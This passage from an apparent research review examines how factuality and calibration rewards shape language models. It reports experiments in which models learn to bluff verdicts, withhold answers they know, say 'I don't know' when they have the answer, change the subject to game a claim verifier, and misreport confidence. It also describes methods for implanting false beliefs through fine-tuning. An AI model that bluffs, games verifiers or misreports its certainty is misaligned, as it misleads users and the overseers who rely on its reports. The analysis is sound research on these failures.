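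The immersive version caused less misalignment than the instructed version on 11 of the 12 facts. In most of the immersive models, the probe scored the false fact above the true one. This is awkward for developers, because the training that did less damage to the model's general behaviour also persuaded it more thoroughly of the false fact.

The comparison between versions is stronger evidence than the correlations because it holds the fact constant. Some facts, such as which ocean is the largest, are harder to dislodge but also more absurd to deny, and absurd answers might cause misalignment in some other way. However, the answers in the two versions also differed in wording, and a program that only counted words could tell them apart 89 percent of the time. The instructed answers also resembled sycophantic text slightly more on all seven facts the researchers checked. The wording might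 therefore have taught the models something about obedience, in addition to any effect of contradicting their beliefs.

If rewards for agreeing with a verifier have a similar effect, a model that learns to write 1955 while believing otherwise might become less trustworthy on other subjects too. But every training answer in the arithmetic and trivia experiments was false, whereas most of the claims a decent verifier rewards are true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tested only supervised fine-tuning on Qwen and Gemma models, and did not test models that write out their reasoning first.

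### Paying for a verdict that nobody checks

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used reinforcement learning with GRPO to study when a reward teaches a model to bluff. Suppose a model must decide whether a program contains a bug. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input that makes the program fail, which a checker can confirm by running the program. It can also answer "correct", which no test can prove. If the reward function gives b for every answer of "correct", a model facing a buggy program can always get b by bluffing that the program is correct.

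Let r be the payment for a confirmed bug, and p the probability that the model's example passes the check when it tries. An honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b, so the attempt pays better when

pr/b > 1

With p = 0.77 and b = 0.6, for instance, r has to be above 0.78.

The main experiments used small logic puzzles instead of programs, because in a puzzle both answers can be checked exactly. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The reward was 1 for a valid proof that the goal follows, r for a complete list of everything that follows, showing that the goal is not on it, and b for asserting without a valid proof that the goal follows. The researchers included b to imitate the bluff about programs. They measured honesty by how often a model gave the right verdict on goals that don't follow.

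The threshold predicted the outcomes fairly well. With a three-billion-parameter model and pr/b = 0.80, honesty fell from about 99 percent to zero. At 1.07, it ended at 94 percent in one run and 96 percent in another. Across seven combinations of models and tasks, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed.

Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 also recovered, and a control experiment called the lottery shows why. In the lottery, an honest verdict earned r at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The average reward was the same at first, but the model could not raise it by writing better certificates. At pr/b = 0.95, all four runs with the real checker fell and then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed. With the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which took pr/b above 1 before bluffing had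 replaced the honest attempts.

The simple threshold leaves out the programs that really are correct. Rewarding "correct" on those also makes the model more likely to give that verdict on buggy ones. To include this pull, Bottman and Oblomkov add a term κ, so that a training step increases honesty when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the success rate on the items for which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull is strong at first and fades as the model settles its answers on the correct programs, so runs just above 1 get worse before they improve. In one coding run, the share of buggy programs that the model identified fell from 66 percent to zero, then rose to 39 percent by step 100. Raising the payment doesn't solve everything either. At pr/b = 3, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy, which is also false.

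Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether the collapsed models still represented the truth by training a probe on the original model, before reinforcement learning, and applying it unchanged to the collapsed models. In ten of these models, between 92 and 99 percent of the time, the probe gave a randomly chosen goal that follows from the rules a higher score than one that doesn't. The models' activations still contained a distinction that the models had almost stopped reporting, and Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models were bluffing.

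The same probe's scores can also be interpreted another way. A score above zero meant "follows" and one below zero meant "doesn't follow". In the models that stayed honest, goals that don't follow averaged between −9 and −18. In the collapsed models, they averaged between +2 and +13, still well below the +22 to +27 of goals that do follow. With its original cutoff, the probe therefore classified 55 to 98 percent of the goals that don't follow as "follows", the same mistake the models now made. The ranking of the scores suggests that the models still knew the answer, but the shift past zero looks more like a partial change of belief.

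The puzzles also make it easy for a model to retain access to the correct answer. The facts and rules are in the prompt, so the model can work out the answer each time, and the answer is still useful because a valid proof gets a higher reward than a bluff. The year Marent joined the water board is stored only in the weights, which training changes, so a memorised fact like this might be more easily lost. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can separate a model's verdicts from information it still has, at least in a small model on a synthetic task.

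### Rewarding a model for acting convinced

Reinforcement learning can also target what a model believes, or only what it appears to believe. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt, because creating a new model for every false fact is slow. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it assumed. Then they tested the model on facts it had never seen.

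They counted a response as showing belief if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, such responses made up 9 percent of the total for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. In one example, the model used a false fact while debugging code, made up an authority for it and dismissed the true version as outdated.

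The model still sometimes wrote things like "the provided facts state that", which suggests that it was following an instruction. So the researchers added a stage of GRPO with no KL penalty. A judge read the model's reasoning and answer, and the reward was 1 if the model acted as if the fact were true and never mentioned where the fact came from, and 0 otherwise. Afterwards the model cited the prompt less, even on kinds of questions the reward hadn't covered. It also held out better when a user told it twice that it was wrong, though not as well as models trained on documents about that one fact. On questions that took the true fact for granted, it did slightly worse than before this stage.

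To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates the activations in a model's middle layers into the words they make more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared while the model was answering. In the original model, these words appeared strongly for a false fact. In the model fine-tuned on documents, they appeared no more strongly for the false fact than for a true one, and the same was true after reinforcement learning.

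This is some evidence that the document training changed what the model treats as true, although a shortage of words for falsehood is only an indirect sign of belief. It is little evidence about the effect of the reward, because the reading was already low before the reward stage began. Sutradhar and Roger warn that reinforcement learning could have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing how much it believed the fact. They also warn that training against one of their measures of belief makes that measure harder to trust.

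They used models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. They expect more capable models to have firmer prior beliefs and to be better at noticing conflicts with what they know, so new beliefs could be harder to install. If that also applies to training with rewards, a stronger model rewarded for matching the misprint would be more likely to write 1955 while still believing 1952.

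## Leaving out what no source confirms

In the cases so far, the documents contained the wrong answer, but more often they contain no answer, as Song and colleagues found in their annotated sample. If a model has learned a fact that no document mentions, such as Ilse Marent's late study of Hungarian, leaving it out may increase the model's reward, though replacing it with a falsehood would not.

### What one more claim is worth

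Under the formula of Xilun Chen and colleagues, leaving aside the bonus for helpfulness, a further claim raises the expected score only if its acceptance probability a exceeds F/(T + 1), the answer's score so far. The expected change is

(F + a)/(T + 2) − F/(T + 1) = [a − F/(T + 1)]/(T + 2)

The better an answer is, the more certain the model must be that the verifier will credit the next claim.

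Suppose a biography of Marent has 19 claims, of which 16 are supported, so it scores 16/20, or 0.800. The model assigns a probability of 1 to the claim that she lectured in Ljubljana in 1961, but searches find only about half of such minor events, so the acceptance probability a is 0.5. Adding the lecture lowers the expected score to 16.5/21, or 0.786. This calculation doesn't use the probability the model assigns to the claim. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a claim on a subject where an accurate verifier can find everything, the acceptance probability is also 0.5, and adding the claim lowers the expected score by the same amount.

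The formula has a second term, λ · log(1 + F), which rewards detail. If the verifier credits the lecture, F rises from 16 to 17 and the term grows by λ · log(18/17), or about 0.057λ. Since this happens half the time, the expected gain is about 0.029λ. To make up for the loss of 0.014, λ must be about 0.5. The next table shows how λ changes the acceptance probability required for a twentieth claim.

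| Detail weight λ | Acceptance probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.36 |

A weight of 0.5 is large, since the detail term in this biography would be worth 1.4, while the share of supported claims is worth at most 1. That weight would also lower the threshold for including guesses as much as for including unsourced knowledge, because the formula depends only on a. In the main model the weight was 0. The helpfulness bonus of 0.1 could still make mentioning the lecture worthwhile, but only if the mention raised the answer's chance of beating the reference answer by about 14 percentage points.

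In early experiments, Xilun Chen and colleagues found that rewarding factuality alone made the model's answers much shorter and less detailed. But their final model's answers contained 23 percent more supported claims than the original model's, and the share of claims that were supported was 23 percentage points higher. This is good evidence that the final model didn't generally resort to short answers, but it doesn't show whether the model withholds knowledge that no source confirms. A true claim without a source never counted as supported, so a model could drop all such claims and still improve on both measures.

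### When only contradictions count

Tong Chen and colleagues penalise only contradictions, so neither the sentence about Marent's Hungarian nor an invented one saying that she kept bees changes the reward, provided that no document mentions bees and the verifier makes no mistakes about either sentence. The model therefore can't learn from the reward which one to keep.

A designer can't solve this by choosing a better reward for "no evidence", because the Hungarian and the bees would still get the same reward. Suppose the designer values a true claim at 1 and a false one at −c, and a share t of the model's unconfirmed claims is true. The average value of an unconfirmed claim is then t − c(1 − t), which is 0 when c is 1 and half of the claims are true. A reward set to this average would be right on average but wrong for every individual claim, since each is worth either 1 or −c. To reward the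 Hungarian more than the bees, the designer would have to base the reward on something other than the documents.

Tong Chen and colleagues discard training questions with fewer than three documents, so the model also never practises on the least documented subjects. When it writes about a minor hydrologist after training, it relies on habits it learned from questions about better-known subjects. It might carry over a habit of leaving out doubtful claims, or it might keep inventing details about subjects on which it has never been corrected.

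### How thin coverage raises the bar

When a model loses c points for a rejected claim, missing documents raise the confidence it needs for a claim to be worth making. The threshold derived earlier is (c/(1 + c) − f)/(s − f), where s is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim and f is the probability that it accepts a false one. If the documents mention fewer of the true facts on a subject, s falls and the threshold rises. The table shows the threshold for c = 1 and f = 0.05.

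| True claims accepted (s) | Credence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | Never worth it |

When s is 0.5, the model must be completely certain of a claim to reach the threshold, and even then it gains nothing on average by stating it. If s is 0.9 for film stars and 0.4 for hydrologists, the model's best policy is to state a claim about a film star that it is 60 percent sure of and leave out a claim about a hydrologist that it is certain of.

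Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality and found that none of the published results held up in full. They also measured how much the verdicts depend on the choice of documents by checking the same biographies twice with the same verifier, once against web search results and once against passages from the person's Wikipedia article. For the untrained model, the web supported an average of 12.0 claims per biography and Wikipedia supported 5.5. Across the methods, the Wikipedia passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. A model rewarded by the Wikipedia verifier would therefore lose reward for most of the facts that a web search could confirm, as if it had invented them. Some of these facts may be in the article but outside the short passages that the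 program retrieved.

A human audit of the web verdicts supports this. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed, 97 percent of the verifier's acceptances were correct, but only 65 percent of its rejections were. If the same shares held for the untrained model's biographies, the verifier would accept about 68 percent of the claims that the search results support and 3 percent of the others. These figures are rough because the audit sample was not representative. They also cover only facts that the search results contain, and true claims that no page mentions would lower s further.

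### Rewarding what the model says and a source confirms

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to stop models from leaving out facts they have learned. They point out that most factuality rewards focus on avoiding errors, which makes models overly cautious. Their method also rewards a model for covering facts it could already state before training.

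They prepare the reward in advance, as follows:

1. The untrained model answers each question eight times, with settings that make the answers vary.
2. A second model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. A verifier compares each claim with ten documents from a copy of Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or "not enough info".
4. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant items, become a checklist for that question.
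5. The supported and refuted claims together become training data for a small truthfulness model, which learns to score a claim between 0 and 1 without looking anything up.

During reinforcement learning, a program compares each new answer with the checklist and counts the items that the answer states correctly, contradicts or misses. The reward has three main parts. The first is the share of all items that the answer states correctly, and the second is the same share counted only among the items it addresses. The third is the truthfulness model's average score for the claims in the answer. Smaller terms cover style, format and excessive length.

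This rewards a model for stating what it knows only if Wikipedia confirms it. If the untrained model mentions Marent's Hungarian in one of its eight answers, the verifier finds nothing about it, so the claim is left out of both the checklist and the truthfulness model's training data. The truthfulness model still scores the claim whenever a new answer contains it. Suppose the checklist has three facts about Marent that each score 0.9, while the claim about Hungarian scores 0.6. Including that claim lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.825. As under the formula of Xilun Chen and colleagues, adding a claim raises the reward only if the claim scores above the average so far.

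Li and colleagues also describe a version in which the truthfulness model scores only the claims that the checklist doesn't cover. An answer with no such claims receives the full score of 1. Mentioning the Hungarian would reduce this part of the reward from 1 to 0.6. No claim outside the checklist can raise it above 1, so an answer can do no better than repeat the checklist.

The method seems to work for confirmed facts. Li and colleagues report that rewards based on FActScore consistently gave up coverage for precision, while their own method had the best balance of the two. How it treats unconfirmed knowledge depends on what the truthfulness model has learned. The model could give the Hungarian a high score if it learned which claims are likely to be true, but would probably give it a low score if it learned which claims sound like Wikipedia. The next table compares how these rewards treat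 the three relations a claim can have to the documents.

| Reward | Supported | Contradicted | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xilun Chen and colleagues | Adds to F and T | Adds only to T | Adds only to T |
| Tong Chen and colleagues | No effect | Reduces the reward to 0 | No effect |
| Li and colleagues, checklist | Credited if on the list | Penalised if it conflicts with the list | Ignored |
| Li and colleagues, truthfulness model | Used in training as true | Used in training as false | Left out of training but still scored |

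### Ignorance or withholding

A trained model may decline to answer a question because it doesn't have the answer, or because it has the answer but has learned not to give answers that earn no credit. This is easier to study with short questions than with biographies, because refusals are easy to count. The table below shows what each explanation predicts.

| Measurement | If the model is ignorant | If it withholds |
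|---|---|---|
| The original model's answers to the same question | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| The trained model's answer when told to guess | Usually wrong | Usually right |
| Number of correct answers after training | About the same | Falls |
| Accuracy on the questions it still answers | Usually rises | Can also rise |

If the original model was right and the trained model guesses wrong, training may instead have erased the knowledge. The measure in the last row, which papers often report, is a poor test because declining to answer for either reason can raise a model's accuracy on the remaining questions.

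Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of withholding in *TruthRL*. They train models on factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. In their main experiment, the prompt also includes retrieved web pages. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.8 percent of the test questions correctly and 43.5 percent wrongly. After training with a language model as the verifier, it answered 56.6 percent correctly and 19.4 percent wrongly, and declined the rest.

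Wei and colleagues then replaced the language-model verifier with a simple rule-based one. The trained model now gave wrong answers to only 3.6 percent of the questions, but it gave no correct answers and declined the remaining 96 percent. (They report accuracy minus errors as −3.6, so accuracy must be 0.) The same model had answered nearly half of the questions correctly before training, so ignorance can't explain this result.

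One of their examples, a question about how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, suggests what may have gone wrong. The reference answer is a sentence saying that she has never won it, and the model's answer is 0. A language model used as the verifier would match these, but a program that compares the wording would not. Suppose the model answers 0 in five of eight attempts, gives a wrong answer in two and answers "I don't know" in one. If the verifier rejects all seven answers, "I don't know" has the highest reward in the group, and training makes it more common at the expense of the correct answer. By the threshold above, if a verifier accepts less than half of a model's correct answers, "I don't know" is the best response even when the model is certain.

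With the language-model verifier, Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. Answering is the better choice when 2p − 1 exceeds this reward, where p is the model's credence in its answer, so each setting implies a different threshold for answering.

| Reward for declining | Credence needed to answer | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
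| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for refusing from 0 to 0.5 increased refusals by 9.7 points. Correct answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6, so nearly two thirds of the added refusals replaced correct answers. This is roughly what we would expect if the model's credence in these answers was between 0.50 and 0.75. The model had some knowledge of the answers but was not confident in them, so it would be harsh to call this withholding.

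On questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with a reward of 0 for declining said "I don't know" 84.5 percent of the time and never gave a correct answer. This looks like an honest admission of ignorance. To identify such questions in the training data, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each from the original model and recorded whether any was correct. If none was, a later refusal is very unlikely to be withholding a known answer. But a single correct answer in 256 may be a lucky guess, so the share of correct answers would better indicate what the model knew.

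A habit of declining can also spread to subjects the model knows well. Wei and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to teach a model to say "I don't know" to the questions it never answered correctly in 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 83.0 percent, while the fine-tuned one solved 2.4 percent and declined 91.3 percent. The model trained with the reward solved 84.6 percent, so training a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer need not have this effect.

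### When a refusal earns a point

*KnowRL: Exploring Knowledgeable Reinforcement Learning for Factuality* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger reward for declining to answer. (It is unrelated to another method called KnowRL, which teaches models what they know.) A correct answer scores 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. Another term rewards the share of facts in the model's written reasoning that a knowledge base supports, so an unsourced fact lowers it as much as a false one. Leaving the other terms aside, an answer with probability p of being correct scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher when p is below two thirds.

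They tested a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. Refusals rose from 20.3 to 40.7 percent, and wrong answers fell from 78.0 to 57.7 percent. Correct answers stayed at about 1.7 percent, or five questions. The added refusals replaced wrong answers almost one for one, as expected if the model was declining questions it could not answer.

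Amatya and colleagues found a much stronger effect when they tested the released model on 500 SimpleQA questions. Refusals rose from 10.2 percent to 93.0 percent, and correct answers fell from nine to two. The published accuracy measure excludes refusals, so it still rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent.

When Amatya and colleagues trained the model themselves, four runs ended with refusal rates of 97 to 100 percent. A fifth, which began with supervised training and used the lower learning rate given in the original paper, kept refusals at about 0.2 percent. They attribute the collapse into refusal to the learning rate and the missing supervised stage. Repairing an error in the check on the reasoning made no difference, so that check wasn't the cause.

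The fall from nine correct answers to two is weak evidence of withholding, because at most seven of the more than 400 added refusals replaced a correct answer. The original model was wrong on 98 percent of the questions it attempted, so it should have declined nearly all of them. SimpleQA is too difficult to reveal much withholding in a model this small, which answers so few of the questions correctly.

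The results of Tong Chen and colleagues allow a more favourable reading. Under their reward, "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns the full point, as a correct answer does. A model that is 90 percent sure could therefore gain slightly by declining, and only the KL penalty and stopping training early limit this. Even so, there was no collapse. When the team told Qwen3-8B that it could decline, training cut its wrong answers from 60.6 to 27.6 percent. When they told it to guess, the trained model was about as accurate as before training.

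This rules out a large loss of knowledge, but not that the model is withholding answers it knows, because a model that does so can still guess well when told to. The number of correct answers it gives when allowed to decline is better evidence, and Tong Chen and colleagues report that this number mostly held steady. So most of the new refusals seem to have replaced errors. Comparing the model's refusals with its guesses on the same questions would show how often it withheld an answer it knew.

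In long answers, the model made nearly as many correct claims as before and far fewer false ones. A claim counted as correct if the retrieved documents supported it, so a true claim they didn't support would count as false. If the model had stopped mentioning Marent's Hungarian, the evaluation would have recorded one fewer hallucination.

### Changing the subject

A model that avoids unsourced claims can also replace them with sourced claims about something else. The five-claim biography of Marent scored 0.5 under the formula of Xilun Chen and colleagues. If the model drops the claims about the water board and the Hungarian and adds ten textbook facts about groundwater, all 13 of its claims are supported and it scores 13/14, or 0.93. The helpfulness bonus is worth at most 0.1, which is too little to reverse this.

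Amatya and colleagues observed such answers from a model trained with this reward, without the helpfulness term. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it might have no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Repeating the training with the helpfulness term made no measurable difference.

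In the repeated run, 36 percent of the biographies contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant, and biographies with more such claims tended to earn more reward. This suggests that the reward favors changing the subject, but not that it taught the model to do so. The model was at the low end of the methods that produced long answers, which ranged from 36 to about 46 percent. These figures are probably too high, since human annotators confirmed only 55 percent of the claims marked irrelevant. The run also had only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and its reward barely rose, so it doesn't show that full training would make a model change the subject more often.

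These answers also don't show how much information the model had about Suarez. It probably had little, in which case the answers hid that lack. If the original model could name his gardens but the trained one described garden designers in general, the trained model would be withholding information. Only a comparison of the two models' answers to the same prompt could show this.

### Whether withholding is dishonest

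A model that leaves out the Hungarian is neither untruthful nor dishonest by the definitions of Evans and colleagues, because it states nothing false and nothing it disbelieves. Writers often leave out true things for brevity or to protect someone's privacy. A historian who omits whatever she can't footnote isn't deceiving her readers, because they know the convention and don't take her silence as evidence that nothing happened.

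Someone reading a model's answer may not know of any such convention. Suppose a patient asks for the side effects of a drug, and the model has learned of a dangerous one from a hospital report that no search engine reaches. If it lists only the side effects that web pages confirm, every item is true, but the patient will reasonably take the list as everything the model could tell her. The omission leaves her with a false belief about her safety, much as a lie would, whether or not we call it dishonest. The model left the side effect out because mentioning it had never earned reward in training, which has nothing to do with her.

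Unlike leaving a fact out, "I don't know" is a statement. If the model firmly believes that Marent joined the water board in 1952 and replies that it doesn't know when she joined, it states something about itself that it has reason to disbelieve. That is dishonest by the same definition that allows leaving the year out of a biography. The rewards for short answers encourage this reply whenever the verifier is unlikely to credit what the model knows. There is some room for doubt, because Wei and colleagues' prompt tells the model to write "I don't know" if it is uncertain as well as if it has no answer. Under that instruction, the phrase is a fair report at a credence of 0.6 but not at 0.99.

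"Details of her private life are not available" also makes a claim, since a reader will take it to describe the historical record. The model may know only that the details are hard to find online.

There is still a case for leaving out unconfirmed claims. A reader can't tell the true ones from the invented ones any better than the verifier can. If most of a model's unconfirmed claims are invented, an answer without them will mislead the reader less often, though it will also omit some true claims. The argument weakens as the model's confidence becomes a better guide to which unconfirmed claims are true.

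The model could also tell the reader how well a claim is supported, for example by writing that it recalls Marent learning Hungarian but knows of no published source. The reader could then decide how much weight to give the claim. The contradiction-only reward does not penalize this sentence. F/(T + 1) penalizes it as much as a flat assertion if the verifier extracts the claim about Hungarian, so the model earns no more reward by disclosing that it knows of no source.

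## Rewards that aim at the model's belief itself

A claim verifier scores what a model writes about the world. Several research groups have tried scoring what a model writes about itself instead, such as how sure it is of an answer or whether it followed its instructions. Others have applied detectors to the model's activations to catch statements it doesn't believe. These methods come closer to rewarding honesty, but each still needs a checker, and the model gets the most reward by producing whatever that checker scores highest.

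### Scoring a stated confidence

Suppose a model has to say what year Ilse Marent joined the Graz water board and state its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the year is right. A scoring rule is a formula that compares this confidence, q, with the outcome, o, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best-known rule is the Brier score, (q − o)², where lower is better. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she actually holds.

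To see that the Brier score is proper, let p be the model's credence in its answer. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The stated confidence appears only in the first term, which is smallest when q = p.

Using the Brier score alone as a reward has a serious flaw. A model with a credence of 0.40 in 1952 can't expect a score better than 0.24, but if it answers "1750" with a confidence of 0, it is certain of a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid it by adding a point for a correct answer:

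R = o − (q − o)²

The expected reward is then p² − (q − p)², so the model still does best to report q = p, and also to choose the answer with the highest p.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 (credence 0.40) | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 1952 (credence 0.40) | 0.90 | −0.09 |
| 1955 (credence 0.35) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1750 (credence 0) | 0 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues prove that combining the two terms is safe only if the Brier term has a weight of at most 1. With a weight of 2, the honest answer "1952, 0.40" has an expected reward of −0.08, so the absurd answer "1750, 0" gets a higher expected reward. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is unsafe at any weight because its penalty has no upper limit. Tan and colleagues also trained models with safe and unsafe formulas. Under the unsafe ones, some models learned to give wrong answers with low confidence on selected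 questions.

This reward is closely related to the penalties discussed earlier, which make answering worthwhile only above some required confidence t. Suppose an outside program releases the model's answer whenever q is at least t, and the model then receives a reward of o − t. He et al. show that averaging this reward over every t from 0 to 1, then doubling it, gives the reward of Damani et al. Training with this reward in effect trains the model for every threshold at once, and the developer can choose one afterwards.

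### What calibration training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt contained eight paragraphs, but often one or both of the relevant ones were missing. The table compares the original model with three alternatives. The first was trained with a reward only for correct answers. The second paired that model with a separate classifier trained to predict whether its answers were right. The third was trained with the combined reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, after grouping answers by confidence.

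| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy on new tasks (%) | Calibration error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The combined reward made the model far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. On the new tasks, ordinary training worsened calibration, while the combined reward roughly halved the original error. The average gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy is still large, so the model had not learned to estimate its own reliability on all tasks.

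A low calibration error can also be easy to get, because a model that is right 62 percent of the time would have none if it said "0.62" after every answer. A better test is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the model trained with the combined reward gave the right one more confidence 69 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the classifier and 50 percent for guessing. On the new tasks, the model scored 68 percent and the classifier 58. This suggests that the model used something about its own answers that a separate classifier could not learn as well, but Damani and colleagues did not isolate what it was.

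Like the other rewards, the scoring rule depends on how often the answers are right, not directly on the model's credence. If a model's credence in a class of answers is 90 percent but only 60 percent of them are right, training pushes its reported confidence towards 60 percent. The reports then match the credence only if training also moves the credence to 60 percent.

### When the outcome is a verdict

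The outcome o in the formula is whatever the checker records. For a mathematics problem with a reliable answer key, this record is close to the truth. Even in the experiment above, though, a program counted an answer as correct only if its text exactly matched the reference. A model that was sure of the answer but unsure of the expected wording would score best by reporting less confidence than it had in the answer.

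If a claim verifier supplies the outcome, the acceptance probability a takes the place of p, and the expected reward becomes

a² − (q − a)²

The best report is therefore *a*. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward and similarly describes its optimum as the expected value of a variable that records whether the answer is valid. The next table applies this to the earlier examples, in which the verifier makes random mistakes about the water board and patterned ones about the groundwater, and rarely finds any page about Marent's Hungarian.

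| Claim | Credence p | Acceptance probability a | Best stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marent joined the water board in 1952 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Graz has 55 million cubic metres of groundwater (revised figure) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Graz has 40 million cubic metres of groundwater (old figure) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Marent learned Hungarian late in life | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Random mistakes by the verifier do little harm here, and a reader who knows how often it accepts true and false claims can even convert a back into p. Patterned mistakes do much more harm. When asked about the groundwater, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the old figure with a stated confidence of 85 percent, although by its own estimate that figure is probably wrong. That answer has an expected reward of 0.72, compared with −0.45 for giving the revised figure with the model's real confidence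 of 0.90. Training therefore rewards the model for misreporting its certainty as well as the figure, and a calibration test that used the same verifier would not detect this.

For the sentence about Hungarian, the scoring rule improves on the rewards discussed earlier in one respect. Those rewards often give the model a reason to leave the claim out. Under the scoring rule, the best report has an expected reward of a², which is never negative, so the model has no reason to omit the claim if silence earns 0. It does have a reason to say that it is only 5 percent sure. A reader would at least learn of the claim, though the number would make it look like a wild guess.

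That number would be an honest answer if a developer asked how likely a web search is to confirm the claim. The problem is calling it the probability that the claim is true. A developer could ask for both numbers, but the verifier can only score the one about the search.

### A current example

*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, trains models to label the reliability of each step of their reasoning before they write an answer. The researchers create the labels by running VeriScore on each step, which counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a chosen threshold. GPT-5 rewrites the original answer to rely only on the reliable steps, and the model learns to produce the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. Smaller models also learn from a larger one already trained this way.

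The method uses supervised training rather than a scoring-rule reward, but the effect is much the same. Ordinary language-model training minimises the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, so a model trained on these labels does best by predicting how often VeriScore would pass a given kind of step. The paper calls this knowing what the model knows, but strictly the model is learning what the verifier will confirm.

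On five tests of long answers, the labels and rewriting raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 71.8, compared with 68.0 for reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward. The score combines the share of supported claims with a measure of their number. The labels also affect what the model includes. Answers got shorter when the researchers changed labels from reliable to unreliable, and longer when they made the opposite change. These tests also used VeriScore as the judge, so they can't show whether the model's labels match the truth where VeriScore is wrong.

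For Marent, the step about Hungarian would probably get the label "unreliable" and be left out of the answer, but it would remain in the reasoning. Someone who read the reasoning could see that the model had considered the claim and omitted it, which the answer alone would not show.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A developer could reward consistency instead of relying on documents. *KnowRL: Teaching Language Models to Know What They Know* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) does this for a model's judgments about which tasks it can perform. The model invents tasks it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges each one eight times. The reward for a task is the share of judgments that agree with the majority. If six of the eight judgments are "feasible", the reward is 0.75, whether or not the model can do the task.

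The policy that earns the most reward is to propose only tasks on which the model's judgment never varies. A text-only model, for instance, will reliably say that it can't generate images. Kale and Dhami saw their models drift this way, towards tasks that were too simple or too complicated and towards wording that made agreement more likely. They added filters to remove such tasks, along with near-duplicates and badly written ones.

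After 30 rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a test of its own generated tasks had risen from 33.6 to 43.0 percent. (The 28 percent gain that the paper reports is relative.) Like the training, that test measures agreement between the model's own judgments, so one would expect improvement. A more informative test is SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, where the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1 to 63.1. Training on consistency alone seems to have made the model somewhat better at recognising unanswerable questions. The paper compares the trained models only with the originals, so other kinds of training might have helped as much.

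Applied to facts, the same idea would favour whatever answer a model already gives most often. If the model is usually right, this makes it right more consistently. If it writes 1955 in six answers out of eight, training would push it towards 1955 every time. The reward would be the same if 1955 were wrong, because the model's own majority answer serves as the verifier.

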